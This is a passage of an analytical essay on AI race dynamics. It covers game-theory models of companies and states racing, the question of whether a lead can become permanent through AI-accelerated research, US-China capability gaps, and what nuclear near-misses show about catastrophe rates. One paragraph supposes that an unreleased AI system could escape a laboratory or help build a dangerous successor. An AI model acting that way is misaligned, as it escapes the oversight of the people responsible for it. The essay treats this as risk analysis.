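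The condition holds when two companies earn more in total by racing together than they would if one raced and the other stood still. With r + λ at 3.3, it fails, because racing together is worth about 0.87 to the pair and letting one race alone is worth about 1.00. More patient companies might therefore earn more through some other arrangement, such as taking turns in the lead, than by racing side by side. Such an arrangement wouldn't necessarily be safer, since the company in front could still run far ahead of safety. Between the two cutoffs, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which sufficiently patient companies cooperate by taking turns that put everyone else's lives at risk, and both earn more than they would by pacing.

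The companies in the model lose only their profits in a disaster. If they also cared about the other harm it would do, they would be more willing to pace. For example, if a company counted the deaths of its customers and staff as a loss equal to all its remaining profits, a disaster would be twice as bad for it, so it would treat a 3% hazard like a 6% one, and pacing would become possible. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but governments presumably care more than companies about whether their citizens survive. This makes the "racing only" result less convincing for states, unless their leaders fear losing to the other side about as much as they fear disaster.

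### Threats and hidden models

Companies between the cutoffs can keep each other pacing with a threat. Both pace unless one of them races, and from then on both race forever. At a hazard of 7% a year, a company that cheated would get a future worth 0.37 instead of 0.40, so neither cheats. The threat is believable in the sense that racing is the best response to a rival that races.

The threat never to forgive a breach is less believable if the companies can talk, because soon after a brief breach, both would still gain by forgiving it and waiting for safety to catch up. A company that expects forgiveness has less reason to hold back. And if the companies really would never forgive, a single false alarm could start a race that ends in certain disaster. False alarms can't happen in the basic model because each company sees the other's progress perfectly.

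In practice, a laboratory's best model may spend months in internal use before outsiders know what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay between development and deployment, during which a rival sees nothing. A company that secretly races during this delay builds a lead that its rival can never close, because afterwards both race at full speed. A longer delay makes this lead larger and cheating more tempting.

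With the numbers used above, their formula gives a longest tolerable delay of about 10 months at a hazard of 6% a year, two years at 7% and six years at 9%. Above 10%, pacing can survive any delay, because a company would choose to pace even if its rival had secretly started racing. Below 5%, pacing fails however open the companies are. Secrecy therefore matters most when the hazard is barely high enough for pacing to be possible.

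Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from letting an outside evaluator watch their internal work, since this would shorten the delay. They may understate the case for such monitoring, because in this version of their model a hidden system creates no danger until its owner deploys it. A real system could escape from a laboratory or help build a dangerous successor before it was deployed.

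### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* models a simpler choice. Each company advances at full speed until it chooses to stop, and it can never restart. The danger comes from developing new technology (transition risk, in the earlier terms), so it disappears if both companies stop. They then keep earning profits from what they have already built.

Fudenberg and Koh show that if each company sees immediately when the other has stopped, the race can't continue beyond a certain level of technology. At this level, the hazard is at least as large as the percentage increase in profit a company would get from a little more progress if its rival stood still. A company that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither needs to fear being left behind. The argument also works with more than two companies.

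That level may still be very dangerous. In one of their examples, two companies compete for shares of a growing market, and the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and rises exponentially. A company whose rival never started would stop after about 1.9 units of time, with a 56% chance of having avoided disaster. When both compete, there is an equilibrium in which they stop together after about 3.5 units, with only a 22% chance of having avoided disaster.

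Slow news can remove even that limit. If a company takes a long time to notice that its rival has stopped, the rival loses ground in the meantime and remains exposed to the danger. Each may then prefer never to stop, in which case disaster is certain. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, racing brings disaster after one unit of time on average, and racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units to arrive on average. Even very poor monitoring could therefore rule out an endless race, but this result assumes very patient companies. If they discounted the future ten times as heavily, news would have to arrive within 1.5 units on average to rule it out.

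When news arrives quickly enough, the race must end, but each company would like the other to stop first. Both may therefore go somewhat too far while they wait. The faster news arrives, the less either company gains by waiting, and the less they overshoot.

The companies also need some trust in each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each rival might be irrational and keep racing whatever happens. A company that thinks this is too likely will race, and so will a rational rival that has the same fear about it. A little trust can be enough. In the same example, a safe future after both stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing for ever, so stopping can be worthwhile even if the rival is probably irrational.

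But better monitoring doesn't always help. Suppose each company thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, the companies can agree to stop on the same date, because racing on while waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops, and every equilibrium ends in ruin. If it takes less than about 0.6 units, a company can risk stopping first and rely on a rational rival to follow quickly.

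### Assumptions that make the race endless

The race in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can continue forever partly because of the profit formula, in which each further unit of capability multiplies a company's profit by the same factor, however advanced its technology is. If the gains shrank as AI improved, the hazard could eventually outweigh them, and companies that had raced for decades might want to stop. The companies also don't care less about extra profit as they get richer, whereas the planner in the growth models does.

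Disaster is certain only on the assumption that nobody learns to handle systems beyond the safety line. In the model, a system two units ahead of safety is as dangerous in year 200 as in year 20. If the risk of disaster instead started at 3% a year and halved every decade, the companies would have a 65% chance of surviving forever. They would have even less reason to slow down, but the race could go on indefinitely.

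Treating the speed of safety progress as fixed also ignores that real companies do much of the safety research themselves and can decide how much computing power to give it. A pause could then speed up safety work, as in Gan's scenario, which would make pacing more attractive. But safety progress protects both companies, so each might leave the work to the other. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

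Considering only two companies probably makes restraint look easier than it is. The danger depends on whichever company is ahead. If a third company never slowed down, it would eventually take the lead, after which the other two would gain no safety by holding back. Their agreement would last only if they could slow the third company too or expected it to stop on its own.

Disaster in the model is also all or nothing, so the companies never suffer a smaller accident that could change their estimate of the danger or lead a frightened public to demand controls. They know the hazard rate exactly from the beginning, whereas real companies' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Two real companies could therefore disagree about which side of a cutoff they were on, and the less worried one would be hard to restrain.

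### Races with a finishing line

Most other formal models include a prize that competitors can win, so the race generally has to end. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that companies divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. Splitting the same resources among more companies makes each put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

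Above a critical market size, the companies race even though reaching AGI does more harm than good on average, including to themselves. Dziuda gives much the same reason as Tan does for states, that a company would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it took part, according to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). Giving each company more resources always speeds up AGI, but when there are few companies it can also make the result safer, because they then have enough for both speed and safety.

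Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also find that a company can sometimes make everyone better off by committing to go more slowly, since its competitors then feel less pressure and slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, by contrast, the leader loses by slowing down alone because its rival will race whatever the leader does.

Legal liability might also restrain a race for a prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* points out that a developer can't tell beforehand whether a misaligned system would do limited damage or kill everyone. Nobody could collect compensation if everyone died, but the prospect of paying for limited damage could stop the developer from releasing the system.

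In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. The result depends mainly on how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be compared with how good it would be to win safely.

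When the states are equally capable and fairly certain what it takes to build superintelligence, and the winner takes everything, the formulas give a pattern much like Fudenberg and Koh's. If the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each wants to pause if the other does and race if the other races. Above that, each pauses regardless of what the other does. Greater uncertainty about the technology lowers both thresholds, to about 0.8 and 2.2 in another case, because a state that cuts corners is then less sure of overtaking its rival.

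In an unequal race, the leader may be confident enough of winning to pause, while the state behind sees racing as its only chance. A moratorium would then fail even though the stronger state wanted one.

But the model covers a single decision, and it doesn't allow an endless race. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the race stops when one state develops superintelligence, although the loser might well keep trying to build its own. Their moratorium doesn't last forever either, because even when both states pause, the payoff formula includes a winner, as though both had taken a slower, safer route to superintelligence. The model therefore gives two states a good reason to take more care, but it can't show that they would keep refusing to build superintelligence year after year.

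The draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes time and learning in its model. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, at speeds that depend partly on luck. In every period, each state can wait, deploy a version it understands well, or deploy a more powerful version that is more likely to win the competition but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that is behind can catch up with the other or overtake it.

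They find that safety improvements can backfire. In one example with fairly low hostility, both states deploy the most powerful version of the technology whenever its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17% per attempt. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the state that is behind holds off, and above 20% there is an equilibrium in which both hold off. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make disaster more likely overall. Large enough improvements still help, because the added safety outweighs the states' greater willingness to deploy.

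The gap between the states also matters. When they are very hostile and the weaker one still has a realistic chance of winning by cutting corners, the competition can be more dangerous than if they were level. A state that is hopelessly behind tends to wait, and one that catches up has less need to gamble. Helping a weaker rival catch up could therefore make both sides safer in some cases, though when hostility is lower it can make them less safe.

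Stafford and colleagues give a game that never ends a payoff worse than winning but better than losing, but such a game never happens in equilibrium. Sooner or later one of the states learns everything there is to know about the technology. It then wins by deploying the most powerful version, which it can do without any risk of failure or disaster. The competition could continue forever only if there were always another dangerous technology to master, and if mastering one never gave a state enough power to keep its rival from the next.

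## Whether a lead can become permanent

Whether a lead of a few months could end the race depends partly on how fast AI improves and whether the leader's own AI speeds up that improvement.

### What four months are worth

If capability doubles at a steady rate, as in Millidge's example, a developer that stays a fixed time ahead of its follower also stays more capable by a fixed ratio. With a doubling every four months, a developer with a four-month lead stays twice as capable as its follower for as long as the race lasts.

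But better AI may speed up the work of improving AI. A simple equation for this is

dx/dt = x²

where x is capability and t is time in months. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. The solution is x = 1/(T − t), which grows without limit as t approaches T. Twelve months before T, the leader is at 1/12. The follower is where the leader was four months earlier, at 1/16, so the leader is 1.33 times as capable. Four months before T the ratio is 2, and one month before T it is 5.

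The follower stays exactly four months behind the whole time, so anyone who tracked this race only in months would not see the leader pulling away.

AI capability can't grow without limit, because chips, electricity and the time experiments take all constrain progress. If these constraints keep the doubling time from falling below one month, the ratio levels off at 16, since the leader doubles four times during its four-month lead. If progress eventually stops altogether, the follower reaches the same level four months later and the lead disappears, unless the leader has already used it to win.

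Both equations are only illustrations, and "five times as capable" has no agreed meaning. They also assume that the follower takes the leader's path at the same speed. The lag in months can change too, because a follower may go faster if it can copy the leader and slower if it has few chips.

### How long leaders stay ahead

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index of AI capabilities for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest after GPT-4's was just over three months.

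The short time each model stays in the lead is good evidence that nobody has yet turned first place into a lasting advantage, but it measures turnover among models, so a company that beats its own record counts as a new leader. Epoch AI lists the reasoning models that set records from September 2024. The first five were o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro, and OpenAI made all of them except Gemini. The lead therefore changed four times but passed between companies only twice. Companies also release models more often than they used to, which shortens the time each model leads.

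A better test of catching up is the lag of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives estimates of around three months behind the best closed models in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI also gives the May gap as eight points on its index. That is nearly seven months of progress at the index's usual rate of 14 points a year, so the two measures of the May gap differ by almost three months.

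The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* that a lagging model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader, because companies release models in steps. The measured lag therefore depends on whether an analyst compares the model with the leader scoring just above it or the one just below. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to both sides' scores and compare the curves.

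The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen. It finds that the public ones understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. If so, a lag of four months on public benchmarks could be nearly eight.

Tests of hacking ability give similar figures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow tasks, and as well as Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer simulated attacks. That puts it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months in AISI's earlier evaluations. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight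 model at hacking when it was released, but found it significantly weaker than the best closed American models. In October, Epoch put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so their results don't show that the gap narrowed and then widened.

A lead doesn't protect anyone from a follower whose models are already dangerous, and a model that is half a year behind can still do a lot of damage. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

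### The distance between the United States and China

The lead has moved back and forth between companies, but every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Other measures put the gap at only a few percent. Stanford University's AI Index described it as "effectively closed" in 2026, with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the lead had fallen to 3%, from 15% earlier in the year. The estimate used LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's scored 81.1.

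Percentages like these are hard to interpret. DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 points out of 100 and Anthropic's missed 16.6, so DeepSeek's shortfall was 14% larger. Near the top of a test, even a much better model can score only slightly higher. The Arena leaderboard instead rates models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic at 1,503 points and Alibaba at 1,449. As in chess, a 54-point lead means the higher-rated side should win about 58% of the time. These ratings may also understate a gap in ability, because someone who wants help with a letter may barely notice the difference between two models, even if only one of them could carry out a month of research.

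The gap also seems to have widened since those comparisons. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scores 47. Its estimate of a gap of up to nine months depends partly on whether American companies can prevent *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. The best current estimate is therefore probably seven to nine months. If capability doubles every four months, the leading American model would be 3.4 to 4.8 times as capable as the best Chinese one.

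Chips explain much of the recent change. Tom's Hardware reports that the US government has tightened its rules on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and that Zhipu has delayed releases as a result. Huawei's next AI chip will perform about 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that this can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips and memory. She also cites research on 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions.

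A gap that export controls widen could narrow again if China learned to make better chips or found new ways to rent foreign ones. Such a gap is therefore weak evidence that leads grow by themselves, since that would require the leader's AI to widen the gap.

### AI that speeds up AI research

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives the main results, which METR published on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. Humans still direct the research, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous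 work would soon play a larger part.

Many people expected much less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors.)

Anthropic employees who used its best internal model gave a far larger figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. They may have exaggerated, but both figures could be roughly right. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast, but the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before, the work as a whole goes about 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did the first half instantly, the whole would go only twice as fast.

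METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, reports no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up risked giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). So Anthropic thinks it knows something that would help its competitors, which makes a lasting lead more likely, but it also thinks they could use it if they found out, which makes a lasting lead less likely.

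Anthropic and its critics also disagree about whether the rate of progress has doubled. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a specified acceleration of AI research. When the company released Fable 5.2 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, it estimated a speed-up of 1.88 times but said it believed the model's internal use did not double the rate of progress. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that 32 of the company's 100 re-estimates were 2 or more. He adds that the next day Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

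The rate of progress can double without becoming self-reinforcing. Epoch's public index rose in a straight line at 14 points a year from September 2024, with no sign of the upward curve that a feedback loop should produce. Starting from o1's score in December 2024, that rate gives a score of about 169 by November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 174, about four months ahead of the line, but the uncertainty in a single model's score is easily that large. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration becomes clear only when analysts include Anthropic's unreleased models.

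If progress has moved from one steady rate to another that is twice as fast, capability now doubles every two months instead of every four. A developer with a four-month lead is then four times as capable as its follower instead of twice, and that ratio stays constant. If better AI keeps increasing the rate, as in dx/dt = x², the ratio keeps growing. The growth rate in that equation is 1/(T − t), so if it doubled over the past year, T was 24 months away a year ago and is 12 months away now. A developer with a four-month lead would currently be only 1.33 times as capable as its follower. We would therefore see close competition today in either case, and we can't tell from a single doubling of the rate which case we are in.

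The result also depends on whether rivals get the same help. Suppose the follower keeps gaining 14 points a year while the leader gains 1.9 times as many. A gap of about five points becomes 17 after a year. Mowshowitz says that five points roughly doubles a model's chance of succeeding at a task (which can only be true of tasks it usually fails), so the leader would go from one doubling ahead to more than three. If everyone speeds up equally, the gap doesn't widen in this way. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, and customers can use many of Anthropic's models for their own research. Only the unreleased models give Anthropic an exclusive benefit, and the training run behind Fable 5.2 finished just two or three months before its public release.

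### From a better model to a decisive advantage

Those two or three months are one reason to be cautious about public rankings. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released, and Anthropic already had a newer model. Its competitors presumably have unreleased models too, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than the gap between released models.

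A company that was a year ahead wouldn't put its government a year ahead, because the government would have to get access to the model, and soldiers and factories would have to learn to use it. But a government could take over several companies and combine their chips, which would give it a larger lead than any of them had alone.

A much better model wouldn't necessarily let a country defeat a nuclear-armed state either. Fearon explains his doubts in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The attacker would need a "splendid first strike", which destroys enough of the enemy's arsenal to prevent retaliation. It would have to work the first time, because nobody can test it in the real world. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver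 its bombs. Fearon concludes that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage from AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

The threat of nuclear retaliation is the strongest reason to doubt that a lead between the United States and China could become permanent. Even if the leading country knew that an attack would probably work, a 5% chance of losing its largest cities would be a very good reason not to try. This argument is less persuasive over several decades, because an AI might design a weapon or defence that made the old countermeasures useless. Nuclear deterrence also doesn't protect small countries and companies that have no nuclear weapons.

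Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that governments act on what they believe. The preventive attacks that Katzke and Futerman fear could therefore happen even if the lead was never going to be decisive.

### Drexler's case for restraint

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler argues that nobody can be confident of winning an AI race, which gives the leading powers a reason to cooperate. He notes that experts disagree about what the next AI systems will be able to do and how much computing power they will need, and that governments don't know what their rivals have built or stolen. In 2023, for example, investigators discovered that Chinese hackers had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. He adds that AI-driven research makes the future harder to predict, because cheaper experiments encourage researchers to try unfamiliar designs.

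Confidence in victory could be even more dangerous, because a state that saw itself losing might take desperate measures. Drexler mentions a nuclear explosion high above the sea, whose electromagnetic pulse could wreck data centres hundreds of kilometres away without directly killing anyone. He therefore thinks the leading powers should preserve the uncertainties that discourage attack and start cooperating on things like safety standards and defensive technology. They could keep competing at first and turn towards defence later, once AI made it much cheaper to build.

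Uncertainty about who will win favours restraint only if neither side is too confident. Suppose winning is worth 100 to each side, losing is worth −100, and mutual restraint is worth 40. If both race with an even chance of winning, each gets zero on average, so both would prefer restraint. But a side that believes it has a 90% chance of winning expects 80 from the race, so it would prefer to race. With these numbers, both sides prefer restraint only if each puts its own chances below 70%, and two overconfident governments could easily both exceed that. Even if both were below 70%, each would still need some trust that the other would hold back, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

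Sarah Kreps argues nearly the opposite. She thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period when nobody knows what anyone else's AI can do, because states are then most likely to misjudge one another. A faster and more transparent race might be safer because it would end that period sooner. Her reasoning is persuasive if the race ends with everyone roughly level, but a race that ends with one side clearly ahead produces the situation Drexler fears. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Kreps, adds that speed encourages companies and countries to neglect safety.

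Drexler and Kreps may be talking about different facts. It is much more useful for both governments to know that neither is preparing an attack than to know which of them would win.

### Signs that a lead is compounding

The next year should provide better evidence. If progress follows dx/dt = x² and its rate doubled over the past year, the rate should double again within about six months, by May 2027. If Anthropic's models are still improving at about the current rate then, that version of the feedback argument will be wrong, though weaker feedback could still exist.

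The gap in index points will be more informative than the gap in months, which can stay constant while a leader pulls away. Who falls behind will also matter. If OpenAI and Google keep up with Anthropic while Chinese laboratories drop to 14 months behind, the most likely explanation is a shortage of chips. If Anthropic pulls steadily away from American companies that have as many chips, its own AI is probably helping it in a way they can't copy, and the case for a permanent lead will be much stronger.

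If the leader's rivals were catching up, they would report similar speed-ups within a few months, and an open-weight model would match Fable 5.2 by about the middle of 2027. Studies like METR's inside several companies would make this easier to judge, because a leader that kept its best model secret could appear from outside to have stopped improving.

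## What repeated near-misses show

If no lead ever becomes permanent, the rivals will keep building dangerous systems, and some of those systems will go wrong. People who think humanity can survive this can point to the accidents that ended well. But someone playing Russian roulette also survives every game before the last, so a record of survival doesn't show that the risk is low. The nuclear rivalry is the longest test available, and both optimists and pessimists can cite it as evidence, because it hasn't led to the war Bertrand Russell expected but has repeatedly come close to one, or seemed to.

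### Three nuclear close calls

In *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the think tank Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which they think somebody came close to using nuclear weapons.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. Washington had told Moscow about the charges, but Moscow hadn't told the captain, Valentin Savitsky. He had lost contact with his superiors and thought a war might already have started. According to one officer on board, he said he would fire. He had nuclear torpedoes and didn't need Moscow's permission to use them, but three senior officers on the submarine had to agree. One of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait for orders, and the submarine surfaced.

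In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a general telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that the Soviet Union had launched 220 missiles at the United States. In a second call he corrected the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telling Carter when the general called again to say that no other warning system had detected any missiles. A faulty computer chip had caused the alarm. Seven months earlier, the same warning centre had mistaken a training tape for a real attack.

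One night in September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was covering someone else's shift at a Soviet early-warning station when his screen showed five American missiles. His orders were to pass the warning on at once, since the leadership would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. Petrov thought it odd that the Americans would start a war with only five missiles, and he couldn't see the missiles' trails. He reported a false alarm, then waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later suggested that sunlight reflected toward the satellite had probably set off the warning.

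### Luck or control

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky. They argue that several times a single person prevented disaster by ignoring the rules. Bruno Tertrais disagrees. In *"On the brink"—really?* (2017), he examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had nearly always been careful, and that none of the incidents came very close to war. Gavin's *How Dangerous?* (2020) suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

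Historians disagree even about B-59. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) note in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that in some accounts Savitsky was angry but never close to firing. They collected 60 incidents, including the Second World War, but declined to rate how close each one came to nuclear war because experts disagree so much.

To some extent the two sides are giving different names to the same behaviour. Petrov stayed calm, which Tertrais could call control and Lewis and colleagues call luck. The important question is whether someone else in his place would have done the same, and a less famous incident is a small test of this. In November 1962, after the Soviets had arrested the spy Oleg Penkovsky, his British and American handlers both received his prearranged signal that an attack was imminent. The British handler guessed that the Soviets had broken the code and,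 against his instructions, told nobody. The American passed the warning on. The same signal led to different decisions, as the luck view predicts, but the American's superiors checked the warning and no war followed, which is what the control view predicts.

The 1980 false alarm is better evidence than Petrov's that control, rather than luck, prevented disaster, because a second set of sensors exposed the mistake and would have done so whoever was on duty. If Savitsky really meant to fire, B-59 is the best evidence for luck, because on the other three submarines in his squadron the captain and the political officer could have decided to fire without a third person's agreement.

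Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at "between one in three and even". Stigler (2016) recalls this estimate in *The Danger of False Peril* but questions whether the danger was really so high. If Kennedy was right, the two weeks of the crisis carried as much risk as 40 to 70 years at 1% a year. An average yearly figure can therefore be badly misleading about when the danger comes.

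### Estimates of the yearly chance

Few people have tried to calculate that figure. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled one path to war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They used *fault trees*, which break an accident down into the smaller failures that have to happen first. For example, if there are two serious false alarms a year, 10% of them reach a leader before anyone spots the mistake, and leaders launch in 5% of those cases, the chance of war is 2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 1% a year. Their median estimate was about 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold range.

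Another method is to ask people. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. According to Vice, the engineer Martin Hellman estimated in 2008 that a child at the time had a 10% chance of dying from a nuclear weapon.

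| Estimate | What it covers | As published | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | War by false alarm, US and Russia only | 0.9% a year | 0.9% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hellman | A child's death from a nuclear weapon | 10% over a lifetime | 0.13% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

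The highest of these figures is 18 times the lowest, even though it covers only one way for a war to start. We can't tell from the historical record which is right. If the yearly chance had been 0.9% since 1945, the world would have had about a 49% chance of getting through 80 years without such a war. At 0.05%, it would have had a 96% chance, which is only about twice as high. But the record is strong evidence against a yearly chance of 7%, which would have left a 0.3% chance of getting this far.

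Forecasters don't do much better over short periods. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists forecasts from the autumn of 2022, when people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. One respected group put the chance within a year at 16%, and another put it at 5% six weeks later. Russia didn't use one, but that doesn't show which forecast was more accurate.

### What survivors can't see

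Air safety investigators can compare near-misses with crashes, so they know roughly how many near-misses occur for each crash. Nobody can work out that ratio for a catastrophe that leaves no one to investigate it.

Imagine 2,000 civilisations that each face ten near-misses. In half of them, each near-miss has a 1% chance of being fatal, and in the other half the chance is 20%. About 904 of the safer civilisations and 107 of the more dangerous ones survive all ten. Historians in all 1,011 have the same record of ten near-misses and no disasters. The average chance of a near-miss being fatal was 10.5% at the start, but a historian who estimated it by counting disasters would get zero.

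Survival is still some evidence that a civilisation is of the safer kind. About 89% of survivors live in such civilisations, so for a typical survivor the next near-miss is fatal about 3% of the time. Some philosophers argue that survivors can't count their own survival as evidence because they were bound to observe it, which would leave the figure at 10.5%. Counting the survivors supports 3%, but the count depends on how many civilisations of each kind there were originally, and survivors can't check that because the others are gone.

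This problem is smaller for nuclear weapons than for AI that might kill everyone. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so the fact that none has happened since 1945 is evidence about how likely one is.

Governments also hide their mistakes. Lewis and colleagues warn that there may be many more cases than the ones they found. The details of the Petrov incident came out only many years later, and very little is public about near-misses in China or North Korea. On the other hand, people retell dramatic stories more often than dull ones and can exaggerate them, for example by claiming that a submarine captain nearly started a nuclear war when he only shouted and then calmed down.

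### Ten near-misses in 80 years

Suppose that a rivalry has produced ten near-misses in 80 years and that everyone survived them all. How dangerous is the next one? One standard answer starts from a *uniform prior*, which means that before seeing any evidence we treat every possible chance of death per near-miss, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. After n near-misses without a disaster, the chance that the next is fatal is then

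1 / (n + 2)

After 10 near-misses without a catastrophe, the chance that the next one ends in catastrophe is 1 in 12. Near-misses come every eight years on average, so the chance of catastrophe is about 1% a year.

That figure comes mostly from the assumptions. Someone who starts out believing that near-misses are fatal about one time in 100, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from 100 earlier cases, will lower the odds only to 1 in 110 after ten survivals. That gives about 0.11% a year, a ninth of the first figure.

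The number of near-misses also depends on what counts as one. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) reports 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984, or 144 a year. In 1960, the American warning system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty because a radar in Greenland had picked up an echo from the Moon. A strict historian might accept only three near-misses since 1945, while counting every false alarm at the 1977–1984 rate would give 11,520.

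| Near-misses counted in 80 years | Chance that the next is fatal | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 5 | 0.75% |
| 10 | 1 in 12 | 1.0% |
| 60 | 1 in 62 | 1.2% |
| 11,520 | 1 in 11,522 | 1.25% |

The chance of disaster per near-miss changes by a factor of more than 2,000, but the chance per year stays close to one divided by 80, the number of years without a disaster. With this prior, a long list of near-misses therefore adds little to what we can infer from the number of years alone.

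The last row also shows why the prior can't be right for every definition of a near-miss. There, the prior implies that, before we had any evidence, we should have expected half of all radar glitches to end in nuclear war. An even chance might be a reasonable starting point when a captain has ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, but it is far too high when a radar has picked up an echo from the Moon.

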